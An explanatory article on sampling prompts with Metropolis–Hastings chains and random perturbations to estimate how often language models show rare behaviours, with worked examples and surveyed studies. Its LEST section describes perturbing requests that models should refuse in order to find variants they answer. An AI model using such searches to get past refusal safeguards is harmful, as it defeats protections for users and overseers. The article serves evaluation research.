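# Sampling Prompts with Markov Chains and Random Perturbations to Measure Language Model Behaviour

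## Prompts, behaviour scores and the Metropolis–Hastings rule

To find out how a language model behaves, an evaluator sends it many texts, called prompts, and examines the texts it produces in response. Random prompt sampling is a family of methods for choosing those prompts. The evaluator starts from some prompt, changes it at random, keeps or discards the change by a fixed rule, records the response, and repeats. If the rule is suitable, the visited prompts follow a known probability distribution, so the evaluator can use the record to estimate how often a behaviour occurs as well as to show that it can occur. These methods use the mathematics of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which physicists began to use in the 1950s. Its application to language models is recent, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study of rare events in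 these models as still in its infancy.

Most evaluators use a fixed test set instead. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) contrast typical test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions of queries that deployed models receive each day. A failure that occurs on 1 prompt in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts, but would occur about 10,000 times in a billion queries from the same distribution. An average score would not reveal the failure, because the scores of a model that fails this rarely and a model that never fails both round to 100%.

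Test sets are often unrepresentative as well as small. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that many evaluations consist of handcrafted prompts, synthetic scenarios or examples chosen because they tend to elicit failures. The failure rate on such prompts is a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary users.

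One bad response proves that a behaviour can occur. To claim that it occurs at some rate, the evaluator has to state the distribution of prompts over which the rate holds. If the evaluator also claims that the rate holds in real use, they have to show that the distribution resembles the prompts people actually send.

### Scores, distributions and perturbations

The target model is the language model whose behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. The behaviour score is a number that expresses how strongly the behaviour is present, computed from a response or from the model's output probabilities. For responses that run on far too long, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a score as simple as the number of tokens generated (a token is a word or piece of a word). For responses that fall into loops, it takes the fraction of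 two-token runs that are distinct, does the same for runs of three and four, and subtracts the product of the three fractions from 1. A response with no repeated pair scores 0 and an endless loop scores close to 1. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the evaluator sets a threshold and counts the behaviour as present when the score reaches it.

The reference distribution assigns each prompt x a probability p(x), and any measured rate is relative to this distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses eight artificial distributions, including one of random hexadecimal strings with each token drawn independently. Eshra and colleagues draw a random vector from a Gaussian distribution and use a second language model to convert it into a prompt. Williams and colleagues sample real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

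Anyone can reproduce the hexadecimal distribution exactly, but it has almost no bearing on what users experience. The conversations are directly relevant to use, but nobody can calculate the probability of any particular one, which matters for the methods below. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and they ask readers to treat them as controlled reference measures rather than as rates in deployment.

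A perturbation is a random change to a prompt, from one altered token to a full rewrite. Whether it must preserve the original question depends on the purpose. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats differences between prompt variants as a source of measurement error and requires all variants to measure the same thing, with the task, the inserted content and the answer format held constant. An evaluator who wants to sample across a whole reference distribution doesn't need this restriction.

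### Random prompts and random responses

Chance enters at two places. The prompt is a random draw, and the same prompt can produce different responses, because a language model normally picks each token at random from a distribution it has computed. The overall probability of a behaviour averages over both:

P(behaviour) = Σ p(x) · P(behaviour given x), summed over all prompts x.

Jones and colleagues call the second factor the elicitation probability of the prompt. Suppose one model shows a behaviour every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while another shows it in 1% of responses to every prompt. Both have an overall rate of 1%, so sending each prompt once would not distinguish them. A user who sends one prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once with the second model, but will see it either every time or never with the first.

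The difference also determines how an evaluator should spend a budget. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test result into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to a given question. With N prompts and k responses to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

[ Var(P(behaviour given x)) + Mean(P(behaviour given x) · (1 − P(behaviour given x))) / k ] / N.

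Extra responses per prompt shrink only the part of the variance that is divided by k. For the first model above, that part is zero, so repeats don't help. For the second, it is the whole variance, so a repeat helps as much as a new prompt. Wang found that on common benchmarks, prediction noise typically exceeds data noise when comparing pairs of models, which favours repeats. Rare failures may well be different, since Jones and colleagues report that risk often concentrates in the few queries with the largest elicitation probabilities.

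Several studies remove one of the two sources of chance. Wu and Hilton, like Eshra and colleagues, make the model pick its most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so only the prompt varies. Dorman and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and study rare responses, such as unusually hard-to-read stories from a small model trained on children's tales. Both approaches are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Greedy decoding could give a rate of zero for the second model above if its bad responses are never the most probable ones, even though a user with ordinary settings would see them regularly.

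### What direct Monte Carlo costs

The obvious way to estimate a rate is direct Monte Carlo: draw N prompts independently from the reference distribution, run the target model on each, and divide the number of cases by N. The estimate is right on average. If the true rate is P, its standard error is √(P(1 − P)/N), which for small P is a fraction of about 1/√(NP) of the rate itself. What counts, then, is NP, the expected number of cases. For a rate of 1 in 100,000:

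| Prompts drawn | Expected cases | Standard error relative to the rate | Chance of no case at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 10% | practically none |

100,000 draws are too few to show much about how often the behaviour occurs, and a usable estimate of the rate takes roughly one to ten million. Draws that contain no cases only put an upper limit on the rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 or more at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 draws without a case.

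*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, 2024) shows the same thing on a textbook problem, estimating the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4. That probability is about 1 in 32,000, and direct sampling needs around a million draws to estimate it stably. Drawing from a distribution shifted towards the rare region, and reweighting the draws to correct for the shift, gives similar accuracy with 10,000 draws.

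With language models every draw costs at least one run of the model. To obtain true rates against which to check their methods, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination of model and distribution, which was feasible because their largest model had four layers. For the rarest outputs they considered, at 1 in a billion, even that yields only about four expected cases. Williams and colleagues are candid about the same limit in their own method: a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance that it does is just under 10%.)

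Direct Monte Carlo needs no tuning, its draws are independent, and its error formula does not depend on how long the prompts are or how many of them exist. For a behaviour with a rate of 1%, 10,000 draws bring the relative error down to 10%, so there is little reason to use a more complicated method.

### A distribution that favours high scores

For rarer behaviour the evaluator can draw prompts from a different distribution, the sampling target π, which gives extra weight to prompts with high scores, and correct for this afterwards by reweighting. Wu and Hilton use

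π(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z,

where s(x) is the score of prompt x and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the score counts. A very high T gives back the reference distribution, and a very low one puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring prompts. This form has a justification beyond convenience. Among all distributions it achieves the best trade-off between a high average score and closeness to p, where T is the price of departing from p and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is the measure of departure.

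The normalising constant Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is infeasible to compute. It is the sum of p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) over every possible prompt, and each term requires a run of the target model. The models in Wu and Hilton's study have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ prompts of ten tokens. Without Z, the evaluator can calculate how probable one prompt is relative to another, but not the actual probability of either.

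A Markov chain can sample from π without knowing Z. It is a sequence of random states, here prompts, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. If the evaluator chooses those probabilities well, in the long run the chain visits each prompt in proportion to π.

### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

Metropolis–Hastings is the standard recipe for building such a chain. According to the history in *Computing Bayes* (2022), Metropolis and co-workers introduced the method in 1953 for particular integrals in statistical mechanics, and Hastings turned it into a general statistical technique in 1970, with a rule that accommodates any way of proposing moves. One step from the current prompt x goes like this:

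1. Draw a candidate x' from the proposal distribution Q(x'|x), the probability of suggesting x' when the chain is at x.
2. Run the target model on x' and compute its score.
3. Calculate the acceptance probability A(x→x') = min(1, π(x')Q(x|x') / π(x)Q(x'|x)).
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below A, move to x'. Otherwise stay at x and record x once more.

The repeat in the last step is essential because an evaluator who recorded only accepted moves would undercount the prompts where the chain should stay longer.

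The Metropolis–Hastings rule uses π only in the ratio π(x')/π(x), which equals [p(x') · exp(s(x')/T)/Z] / [p(x) · exp(s(x)/T)/Z], so Z cancels. This leaves the ratio of reference probabilities, p(x')/p(x), and the difference in scores, s(x') − s(x). If the program stores the current prompt's score, each step requires only one score evaluation, for the candidate.

To use the Metropolis–Hastings rule, the evaluator must be able to compute p(x')/p(x). This is trivial when tokens are drawn independently, but impossible for a set of logged conversations with no formula for their probabilities. The score must also be a fixed number for each prompt, which greedy decoding ensures. If responses are random, the evaluator must either score a property of the prompt, such as its elicitation probability, or include the response in the chain's state.

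The proof that the rule works is short. Take two different prompts x and x'. In a chain that already follows π, the probability of being at x and then moving to x' is

π(x) · Q(x'|x) · A(x→x') = min( π(x)Q(x'|x), π(x')Q(x|x') ).

The right-hand side stays the same if x and x' change places, so the flow from x to x' equals the flow from x' to x. This property is called detailed balance. Now write K(x'|x) for the full probability of going from x to x' in one step, including the probability of staying put when x' = x. Summing over all starting points gives

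Σ π(x)K(x'|x) = Σ π(x')K(x|x') = π(x'),

because the probabilities of all moves out of x' add up to 1. If the chain follows π at one step, it follows π at the next.

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares this to people moving between neighbourhoods. At equilibrium, as many people move from A to B as from B to A, so the populations stay constant even though individuals keep moving. Away from equilibrium, the net flows push the populations towards it.

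A chain with an arbitrary starting point converges to π if its proposals can eventually reach every region to which π gives weight and it does not cycle at fixed intervals. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) states these usual conditions and applies the same rule to a model's responses to get better answers. The conditions are mild, but they guarantee convergence only in the long run. They don't determine how quickly the chain moves among those regions, known as its mixing, which is harder to establish.

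### Four prompts

A case small enough to check by hand has four prompts and T = 1.

| Prompt | Reference probability p | Score s | Weight p · exp(s) | Share under π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 22.6% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.408 | 18.4% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 45.4% |

The weights add up to Z = 2.212, and dividing each weight by Z gives the last column. That column is for checking, and the chain never uses it. The average score is 0.3 under the reference distribution and about 1.55 under the sampling target.

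Let the proposal pick one of the other three prompts with equal probability. It is then symmetric, meaning that Q(x'|x) = Q(x|x'), and the acceptance probability reduces to the ratio of the two weights, capped at 1:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.74 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.41 | – |

A proposed move from prompt 1 to prompt 4 always succeeds, since 1.004/0.5 is above 1. The reverse move succeeds with probability 0.5/1.004 ≈ 0.498. Detailed balance holds because the flow from 1 to 4 is 0.226 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.075, and the flow back is 0.454 × 1/3 × 0.498 = 0.075.

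Suppose the chain starts at prompt 1 and the first proposal is prompt 2. The random number is 0.72, above the threshold of 0.60, so the chain stays and records prompt 1 again. The next proposal, prompt 4, is accepted. The chain then rejects prompt 3 because the random number is 0.55 and the threshold is 0.41, so it records prompt 4 a second time. The record is now 1, 1, 4, 4. Once at prompt 4, the chain stays there on about 60% of its steps, and these rejections raise the prompt's share to 45%.

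Suppose the proposal is asymmetric and suggests 4→1 with probability 0.6 but 1→4 with probability 0.2. Such asymmetry is likely when a program or a language model rewrites prompts, because it is easier to turn an odd text into an ordinary one than the reverse. The factor Q(x|x')/Q(x'|x) corrects for it. For the move from 4 to 1 the factor is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, which lowers the acceptance probability from 0.498 to about 0.166. The move from 1 to 4 is still always accepted. The flows balance again, with 0.226 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.045 from 1 to 4 and 0.454 × 0.6 × 0.166 = 0.045 from 4 to 1.

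An evaluator who forgot the correction would get a wrong answer without any error message. On a chain with only prompts 1 and 4, for example, prompt 4 would receive 40% of the visits instead of 67%.

### Sampling and optimisation

An optimiser looks for the prompt with the highest score. In the example, it stops at prompt 4, which shows that a score of 3 is possible. The sampler visits all four prompts in proportion to their weights. Both methods favour high scores and may even use the same moves. Wu and Hilton, for instance, built their proposal distribution from a gradient-based method for optimising prompts. The acceptance rule makes the sampler's visits follow a stated distribution.

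Suppose the reference probability of prompt 4 were 5 in a billion instead of 5 in 100, with prompt 1 taking up the difference. The optimiser's report would stay the same, but the sampler's record would change completely, because the weight of prompt 4 would drop to about one ten-millionth and the chain would hardly ever visit it. Eshra and colleagues make a similar criticism of automated red teaming, the machine search for prompts that cause failures, which they say finds extreme cases but gives up the probabilistic interpretation. That trade-off may be perfectly acceptable to someone who wants examples to fix.

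Sampling and optimisation differ by degree. Simulated annealing, a classic optimisation method, uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule but raises the sampling target to a power that grows during the run. At the tenth power, the symmetric move from prompt 4 to prompt 1 succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in two. In the limit, the chain never moves to a less probable state, so it can get stuck. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas give the example of five states in a row with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, where the chain can step only to a neighbour. Once it reaches the fourth state, it can no longer cross the third to reach the second, which has the highest probability.

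In the example, prompt 4 accounts for 45% of the sampler's visits but has a probability of 5% under the reference distribution. The 45% results from the evaluator's choice of sampling target, so reporting it as the rate of the behaviour would overstate that rate ninefold.

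## Defining which prompts count

In the four-prompt example, the correct rate for prompt 4 was 5% only because the table gave it that probability. With a real model, the evaluator has to decide which prompts belong in the table and how much each one counts. The evaluator must decide this first because every later number depends on it. Suppose a behaviour occurs on 1% of prompts that contain computer code and never on others. Its rate is correctly reported as 1% if the domain consists of code prompts, and as 0.1% if the domain covers all prompts and a tenth of them contain code.

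### Seven ways to define a domain

A domain determines which prompts count. To measure a rate, the evaluator also needs a probability for each prompt, which only some definitions of a domain supply.

| Definition | What it yields | Lets in | Shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent token frequencies | A probability for every prompt | Word salad made of permitted tokens | Tokens not on the list; coherent text gets almost no weight |
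| A language model's probability | A probability for every prompt | Any text, weighted by how typical it is | Nothing outright; odd texts get almost no weight |
| A template with variable slots | A probability for every prompt | All combinations of slot fillers, sensible or not | Any other wording |
| A grammar | Yes or no | Well-formed nonsense | Anything with a syntax error |
| Closeness to a seed prompt | Yes or no | Texts that resemble the seed, even if they mean something else | The same question in very different words |
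| A judge's verdict | Yes or no | Rewordings the judge approves, rightly or wrongly | Texts the judge rejects, rightly or wrongly |
| Logs of real use | Examples, with no formula | Prompts people really sent | Users and products outside the logs, and anything nobody has sent yet |

When tokens are independent, the probability of a prompt is the product of its token probabilities, so changing one token changes only one factor. However, the resulting text is unnatural. For example, a sample from Wu and Hilton's English distribution includes the sequence "is invent School not found from cm". They list token independence as a main limitation and suggest using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution instead.

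A language model supplies such a distribution. It gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. If prompts can vary in length, the product must include the probability that the text ends where it does. Without that factor, the probabilities of all prompts of any given length would sum to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The evaluator needs access to the model's token probabilities, and the prompts to which the model gives high probability may well differ from those users type.

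A template keeps the simple formula but limits the variety of prompts. One of Wu and Hilton's distributions has the form "A for _ R for _ C for _" and so on, with each slot filled by a random word that starts with the given letter. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, uses a looser version in which the tester chooses feature values and a language model writes a prompt to match them. The model occasionally writes a prompt that doesn't match, so knowing the probability of each combination of features is not enough to calculate the probability of each prompt.

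Yes-or-no rules can be crude. In *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), where entrants tested an assistant for car manuals, a valid input had to contain fewer than 25 words, all in English. This excludes any prompt in which a driver misspells a word. The organisers also discarded any input too similar to an earlier one. This saves effort in a search, but it can't define a domain, because whether a prompt counts then depends on what the program generated before it.

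The closeness of two prompts can be measured by the number of edits between them or by the angle between their embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes to represent the meaning of texts. In *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) convert seed prompts to vectors, perturb the vectors and turn the results back into text. They want to find the best prompt for a task, so they don't need a probability for each candidate. An evaluator who used their method to measure a rate would have to assign those probabilities.

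A judge, usually another language model, can apply a rule that can't be written as a formula. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) gives its judge this definition of equivalence: "same intent + same constraints + no added/removed requirements + same meaning." The paper uses the judge as a filter because a model told to preserve a prompt's meaning exactly still changes it occasionally.

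Logs come closest to real use, but they don't cover all of it. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. They left out temporary chats, employee traffic, the Enterprise, API and Codex products, and conversations with attachments. They also sampled uniformly over user turns, so a conversation with 20 eligible turns counts 20 times as much as a conversation with one. This is reasonable for estimating how many responses go wrong, but poor for estimating how many users see a failure.

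An evaluator with logs can run a chain over only the logged prompts, weighting each equally, but this excludes any perturbed prompt. Alternatively, the evaluator can train a language model on the logs and weight prompts by its probabilities. This includes perturbed prompts, but the rate is then measured under an approximation of the logs.

### Soft and hard constraints

There are two ways to build a domain into a chain. A soft constraint includes the reference distribution p(x) in the sampling target as a prior, as in p(x) · exp(s(x)/T). No prompt is forbidden, but a less probable prompt needs a higher score to get the same weight. At T = 1, a prompt 1,000 times less probable than another needs a score 6.9 points higher. At T = 0.1, it needs a score only 0.69 points higher, so a low temperature weakens the constraint. Omitting p(x) removes the constraint, and chains then tend to end up at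 unreadable prompts.

A hard constraint gives zero weight to everything outside a domain D. The distribution the evaluator then wants is

p_D(x) = p(x) · 1[x ∈ D] / P(D),

where 1[x ∈ D] equals 1 for prompts in the domain and 0 for others, and P(D) is the total reference probability of the domain. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, P(D) cancels as Z did, and the chain rejects every candidate outside D. A yes-or-no rule is therefore enough to restrict a reference distribution, but it can't replace one. An evaluator who has only the rule, and sets p(x) to a constant, is measuring a rate in which every valid string counts equally, which is rarely a question anyone has.

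Rejecting invalid candidates yields p_D only if the chain is otherwise correct. An evaluator who instead redraws until a candidate is valid, to avoid rejected steps, changes the proposal distribution. Suppose 90% of the perturbations of prompt A are valid and 30% of those of prompt B. If the original proposal is symmetric and the evaluator doesn't correct for the redrawing, the chain visits each prompt in proportion to its intended weight times its share of valid perturbations, so A gets three times too much weight relative to B.

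A language-model judge may approve a prompt on one call and reject it on the next. If the program calls the judge again each time a prompt is proposed, the hard constraint unintentionally becomes a soft one, and the chain converges to a distribution proportional to p(x) times the judge's probability of approving x. Storing and reusing the first verdict for each prompt restores the hard constraint, although chance then partly determines which prompts count.

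The chain must also be able to reach the whole domain. Suppose each prompt contains a list in round or square brackets, the brackets must match, and the perturbation changes one character at a time. To get from "(1, 2)" to "[1, 2]", the chain would have to pass through "[1, 2)" or "(1, 2]", which are both invalid. If the behaviour occurs on 2% of the prompts with round brackets and 10% of those with square ones, and the two kinds are equally probable, the true rate is 6%, but the estimate from a chain that starts with round brackets will converge to 2%. The evaluator can add a move that changes both brackets at once, or can let the chain pass through invalid prompts at a reduced weight and then delete them from the record, since the valid prompts that remain still have the right proportions.

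### Grammars as the exact case

Most of these difficulties disappear when the domain is defined by a formal grammar, a set of rules for building valid texts, because a program can check without error whether a text belongs to it. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) sample from a language model's distribution restricted to the texts that a grammar permits. They generate test files for software, but the same mathematics applies to prompts.

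The simplest method is to draw texts from the model and discard the invalid ones. The remaining texts exactly follow the model's distribution over valid texts, but there may be few of them. In one test, only 2 of the 500 scripts a model wrote for testing the SQLite database were valid. At that rate, 100 valid scripts would take about 25,000 draws. The usual shortcut is masking, which at each step blocks every token that would make a valid text impossible and rescales the probabilities of the rest. All outputs are then valid, but they don't follow the model's distribution over valid texts.

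For example, a model might start its text with a or b, each with probability 0.5. After a, it continues in the only valid way 1% of the time, and after b, 99% of the time. The two valid texts have probabilities 0.005 and 0.495, so under the restricted distribution 1% of texts should start with a. With masking, 50% do, because masking samples the first token without accounting for how likely a valid continuation is, and then forces the valid continuation.

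Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use masking only as the proposal distribution. Each step cuts the current text at a random point, regenerates the rest with masking, and accepts or rejects the result by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. In the small case, if the cut always falls at the beginning, the chain accepts a move from b to a with probability (0.005 × 0.5)/(0.495 × 0.5) ≈ 0.01 and always accepts the reverse move, which restores the 1 to 99 proportions. They prove that the chain converges if the cut has a non-zero chance of falling at the very start, because the chain can then rewrite the entire text and reach any part of the domain. On synthetic benchmarks, ten steps that always restarted from the beginning reduced the divergence from the model's distribution about fivefold relative to masking alone.

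A grammar can define which prompts count for only a few questions about behaviour. No grammar defines "any polite request for medical advice", for example, so the evaluator uses similarity scores and judges instead.

### Drift from the seed

Similarity scores raise the question of what to compare each candidate with. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. A threshold of 0.95 sounds strict, but it allows an angle of about 18 degrees. If the program compares each candidate only with the previous prompt, the angles can add up:

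| Steps | Largest possible angle from the seed | Cosine at that angle | Average cosine if directions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18° | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 36° | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 55° | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 91° | −0.02 | 0.77 |

In the worst case, where every step turns the same way, the prompt can be at right angles to the seed after five steps, even though each step passed the check. If the directions are random, each step multiplies the average cosine by 0.95, so it takes about 45 steps to fall to 0.1. But a chain usually runs for thousands of steps, and favouring high scores can keep it turning the same way.

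Comparing with the seed removes the drift. Every prompt stays within 18 degrees of the seed, so any two accepted prompts are within 36 degrees of each other. The seed check is a hard constraint because it defines a fixed set of prompts, while the check against the previous prompt only limits the size of each move. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the check against the previous prompt blocks a move and its reverse alike, which preserves detailed balance. But the chain then converges to the reference distribution over everything it can reach in small steps, which could be nearly all text.

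### Filters in practice: LEST

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) uses several such filters together. Its framework, LEST, tests claims that developers make in system cards, the safety documents published with a model. LEST starts from 97 requests that a model should refuse, changes them at random, and looks for changed versions that the model answers.

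LEST has seven operators for changing a prompt. They replace words with related ones of the same part of speech, insert an adjective or adverb, delete one, turn the first person into the third, turn the third into the first, paraphrase the whole request, or swap the social group it mentions for another. The program returns each accepted prompt to the pool, where it may be changed again, so changes accumulate. A candidate must pass a grammar classifier and must not be more than twice as surprising to a small language model as its seed. Another filter discards candidates that are near-copies of their seed or of the prompt they were made from.

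To preserve meaning, LEST requires each prompt's embedding to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the original's, which allows an angle of up to 37 degrees. Because each prompt is compared with the original, repeated changes can't move it steadily further away. The final test set has a stricter minimum of 0.85. Moshood and colleagues exempt the operator that swaps social groups, because naming a different group can move the embedding a long way even when the rest of the request is the same. This exemption makes sense for finding counterexamples, but it would cause trouble in a Markov chain, because the same text could be valid when the swap operator produced it and invalid when the paraphraser did.

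Three annotators checked how well the filters worked. In a sample of 150 changed prompts, 134 (89%) kept the intent of the original, but only 99 (66%) were understandable. The annotators also checked 312 cases in which, according to automated classifiers, a model refused the original prompt and seemed to comply with the changed version. The changed prompt had clearly kept its intent in only 88 of these (28%), and the model had actually complied in only 19 of those 88. Counting every flagged case as a failure would have overstated the number of failures about sixteenfold.

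Comparing 89% with 28% suggests that a prompt that had lost its intent was roughly twenty times as likely to be flagged as one that had kept it. This is to be expected, because a model should answer a request that has become harmless. But it is a serious problem for any sampler that favours high scores, which will move towards prompts that its own filters have wrongly accepted. A 10% error rate among ordinary candidates may be tolerable, but it is a poor guide to the error rate among the prompts where the chain spends most of its time. People should therefore check a separate sample of the high-scoring prompts.

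### How well filters preserve meaning

Earlier studies of text classifiers found the same weakness. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One program turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", and the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. The changes introduced grammatical errors into 38% of the texts.

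Morris and colleagues then found that cosine thresholds of 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences matched human judgement. Applying these thresholds and a grammar checker cut one program's success rate on movie reviews from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate only to 11.6%, while removing the word threshold instead raised it to 52.9%, so most of the classifier's apparent weakness had come from swapped words that weren't synonyms. The 0.98 threshold can't be carried over to LEST, which uses a different embedding model, because each embedding model needs its own comparison with human judgement.

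A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), covered nine word-replacement methods and asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative. The participants gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original. They also disagreed with the official label on 11% of unaltered texts, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. With some methods, people labelled the altered texts hardly better than chance, while other methods had no significant effect. A standard grammar checker performed poorly, finding errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, whereas people reported new errors in 40.6%.

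Changes preserve meaning much more often when nobody has selected them for causing failures. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts the meaning as preserved if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed for it is lost. It tested the four perturbations most likely to do damage: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. A language-model judge, which agreed with human experts 94% of the time, found that only 5 of 2,400 cases failed to preserve the meaning. Those cases involved small edits to critical words, such as splitting "greater than" or deleting the "of" in a statement about quantities.

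*perturber* (2026), a service that generates perturbations, reports a less favourable figure for changes to words. Its judge found that 74% of them kept the original meaning, compared with 100% of changes to formatting and padding. The two studies used different perturbations and judges, but the difference in criterion probably matters too, because a question can lose some of its meaning and still have the same answer. Keeping the same answer is a loose enough criterion for an evaluator who only measures correctness, but it probably isn't strict enough for someone studying tone or refusals.

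*perturber* also checks how much the text has changed, because a judge's approval means little when the new text is nearly identical to the original. It measures the change by edit distance, which correlates less strongly with the judge's verdicts (−0.37) than embedding similarity does (0.57) and so adds more independent information.

Human agreement limits how well any judge can do. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators and an automated judge assessed equivalence on 150 examples. The annotators' agreement with the judge was 0.68 and 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with each other was 0.63, so the judge was about as good as a third person. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that people agreed with its automatic filter on 92% to 98% of paraphrases, depending on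 the dataset. Its results held up under a stricter rule that required several judges to approve each paraphrase. Requiring unanimity is an easy precaution, but judges that make the same mistake will all approve the same bad prompt.

### Four sampling targets

After fixing the domain and the reference distribution, the evaluator chooses the chain's target distribution. Nearly all methods in this field use one of four targets. In each formula, p is the reference distribution, already restricted to the domain if there is a hard constraint.

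- The reference itself, p(x). The share of visits that show the behaviour estimates its rate directly.
- The reference tilted towards a score, p(x) · exp(s(x)/T)/Z, as in the four-prompt example.
- The posterior given an answer y, p(x) · P(y given x)/P(y). This is the distribution of prompts among the occasions on which the target model gives that answer.
- The reference truncated at a score threshold L, p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ L]/P(s ≥ L). Prompts below the threshold get no weight, and those above it keep their relative proportions.

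The prompts from that example, which score 0, 0, 1 and 3, show how much these differ. For the posterior, suppose the target model gives the answer y with probability 0.001 on prompts 1 and 2, 0.02 on prompt 3 and 0.4 on prompt 4.

| Prompt | Reference | Tilted, T = 1 | Posterior given y | Truncated at a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 22.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 13.6% | 1.3% | 0% |
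| 3 | 15% | 18.4% | 12.6% | 75% |
| 4 | 5% | 45.4% | 84.0% | 25% |

The posterior is a special case of tilting, with the logarithm of P(y given x) as the score and T = 1. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) uses the target model's probability for a text as the prior. Instead of running a chain, it trains a second model to produce prompts from an approximation of the posterior. Sampling from the posterior is useful when an evaluator has seen a worrying response and wants to know what kind of prompt tends to lead to it.

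Truncation is a hard constraint that limits the domain to prompts whose score reaches a threshold. Eshra and colleagues reject any candidate that scores below the current threshold and keep the previous state. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of target for a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. As with the brackets, a high threshold can split the domain into separate regions, and small changes can't move the chain from one to another.

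In the posterior and the truncated reference, the normalising constant is a rate the evaluator may want to know. P(y) is the overall probability of the answer (2.4% in the example), and P(s ≥ L) is the probability of a score at or above the threshold (20%). The Metropolis–Hastings rule works without these constants, so a chain run on either target alone produces examples of the behaviour but no estimate of how often it occurs.

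## Independent random perturbations and how to test their effect

An evaluator who only wants to know how a model reacts to small changes in a prompt can use independent random perturbations instead of a Markov chain. In the simplest design, a program makes many variants, each directly from the seed prompt, and sends them all to the target model. No variant depends on another, so there is no acceptance rule and no mixing to check. The reference distribution is the set of variants the program can produce, with the probability of each.

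*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to benchmark questions. For each question, it estimates the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly, typically from 7 to 10 of them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the median model's result on the original wording differed from its result on the majority of wordings for 11% of questions.

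### Four kinds of perturbation

Typographical noise tests whether a model handles the typing errors that real users make. Format changes, such as extra line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt, test whether it depends on layout. Paraphrases test whether it responds to the request or to the particular wording. Irrelevant inserted strings test whether text that should not matter changes its behaviour.

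Models reacted differently to these perturbations in the *Brittlebench* experiments of Romanou and colleagues. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level noise | Padding with special characters | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
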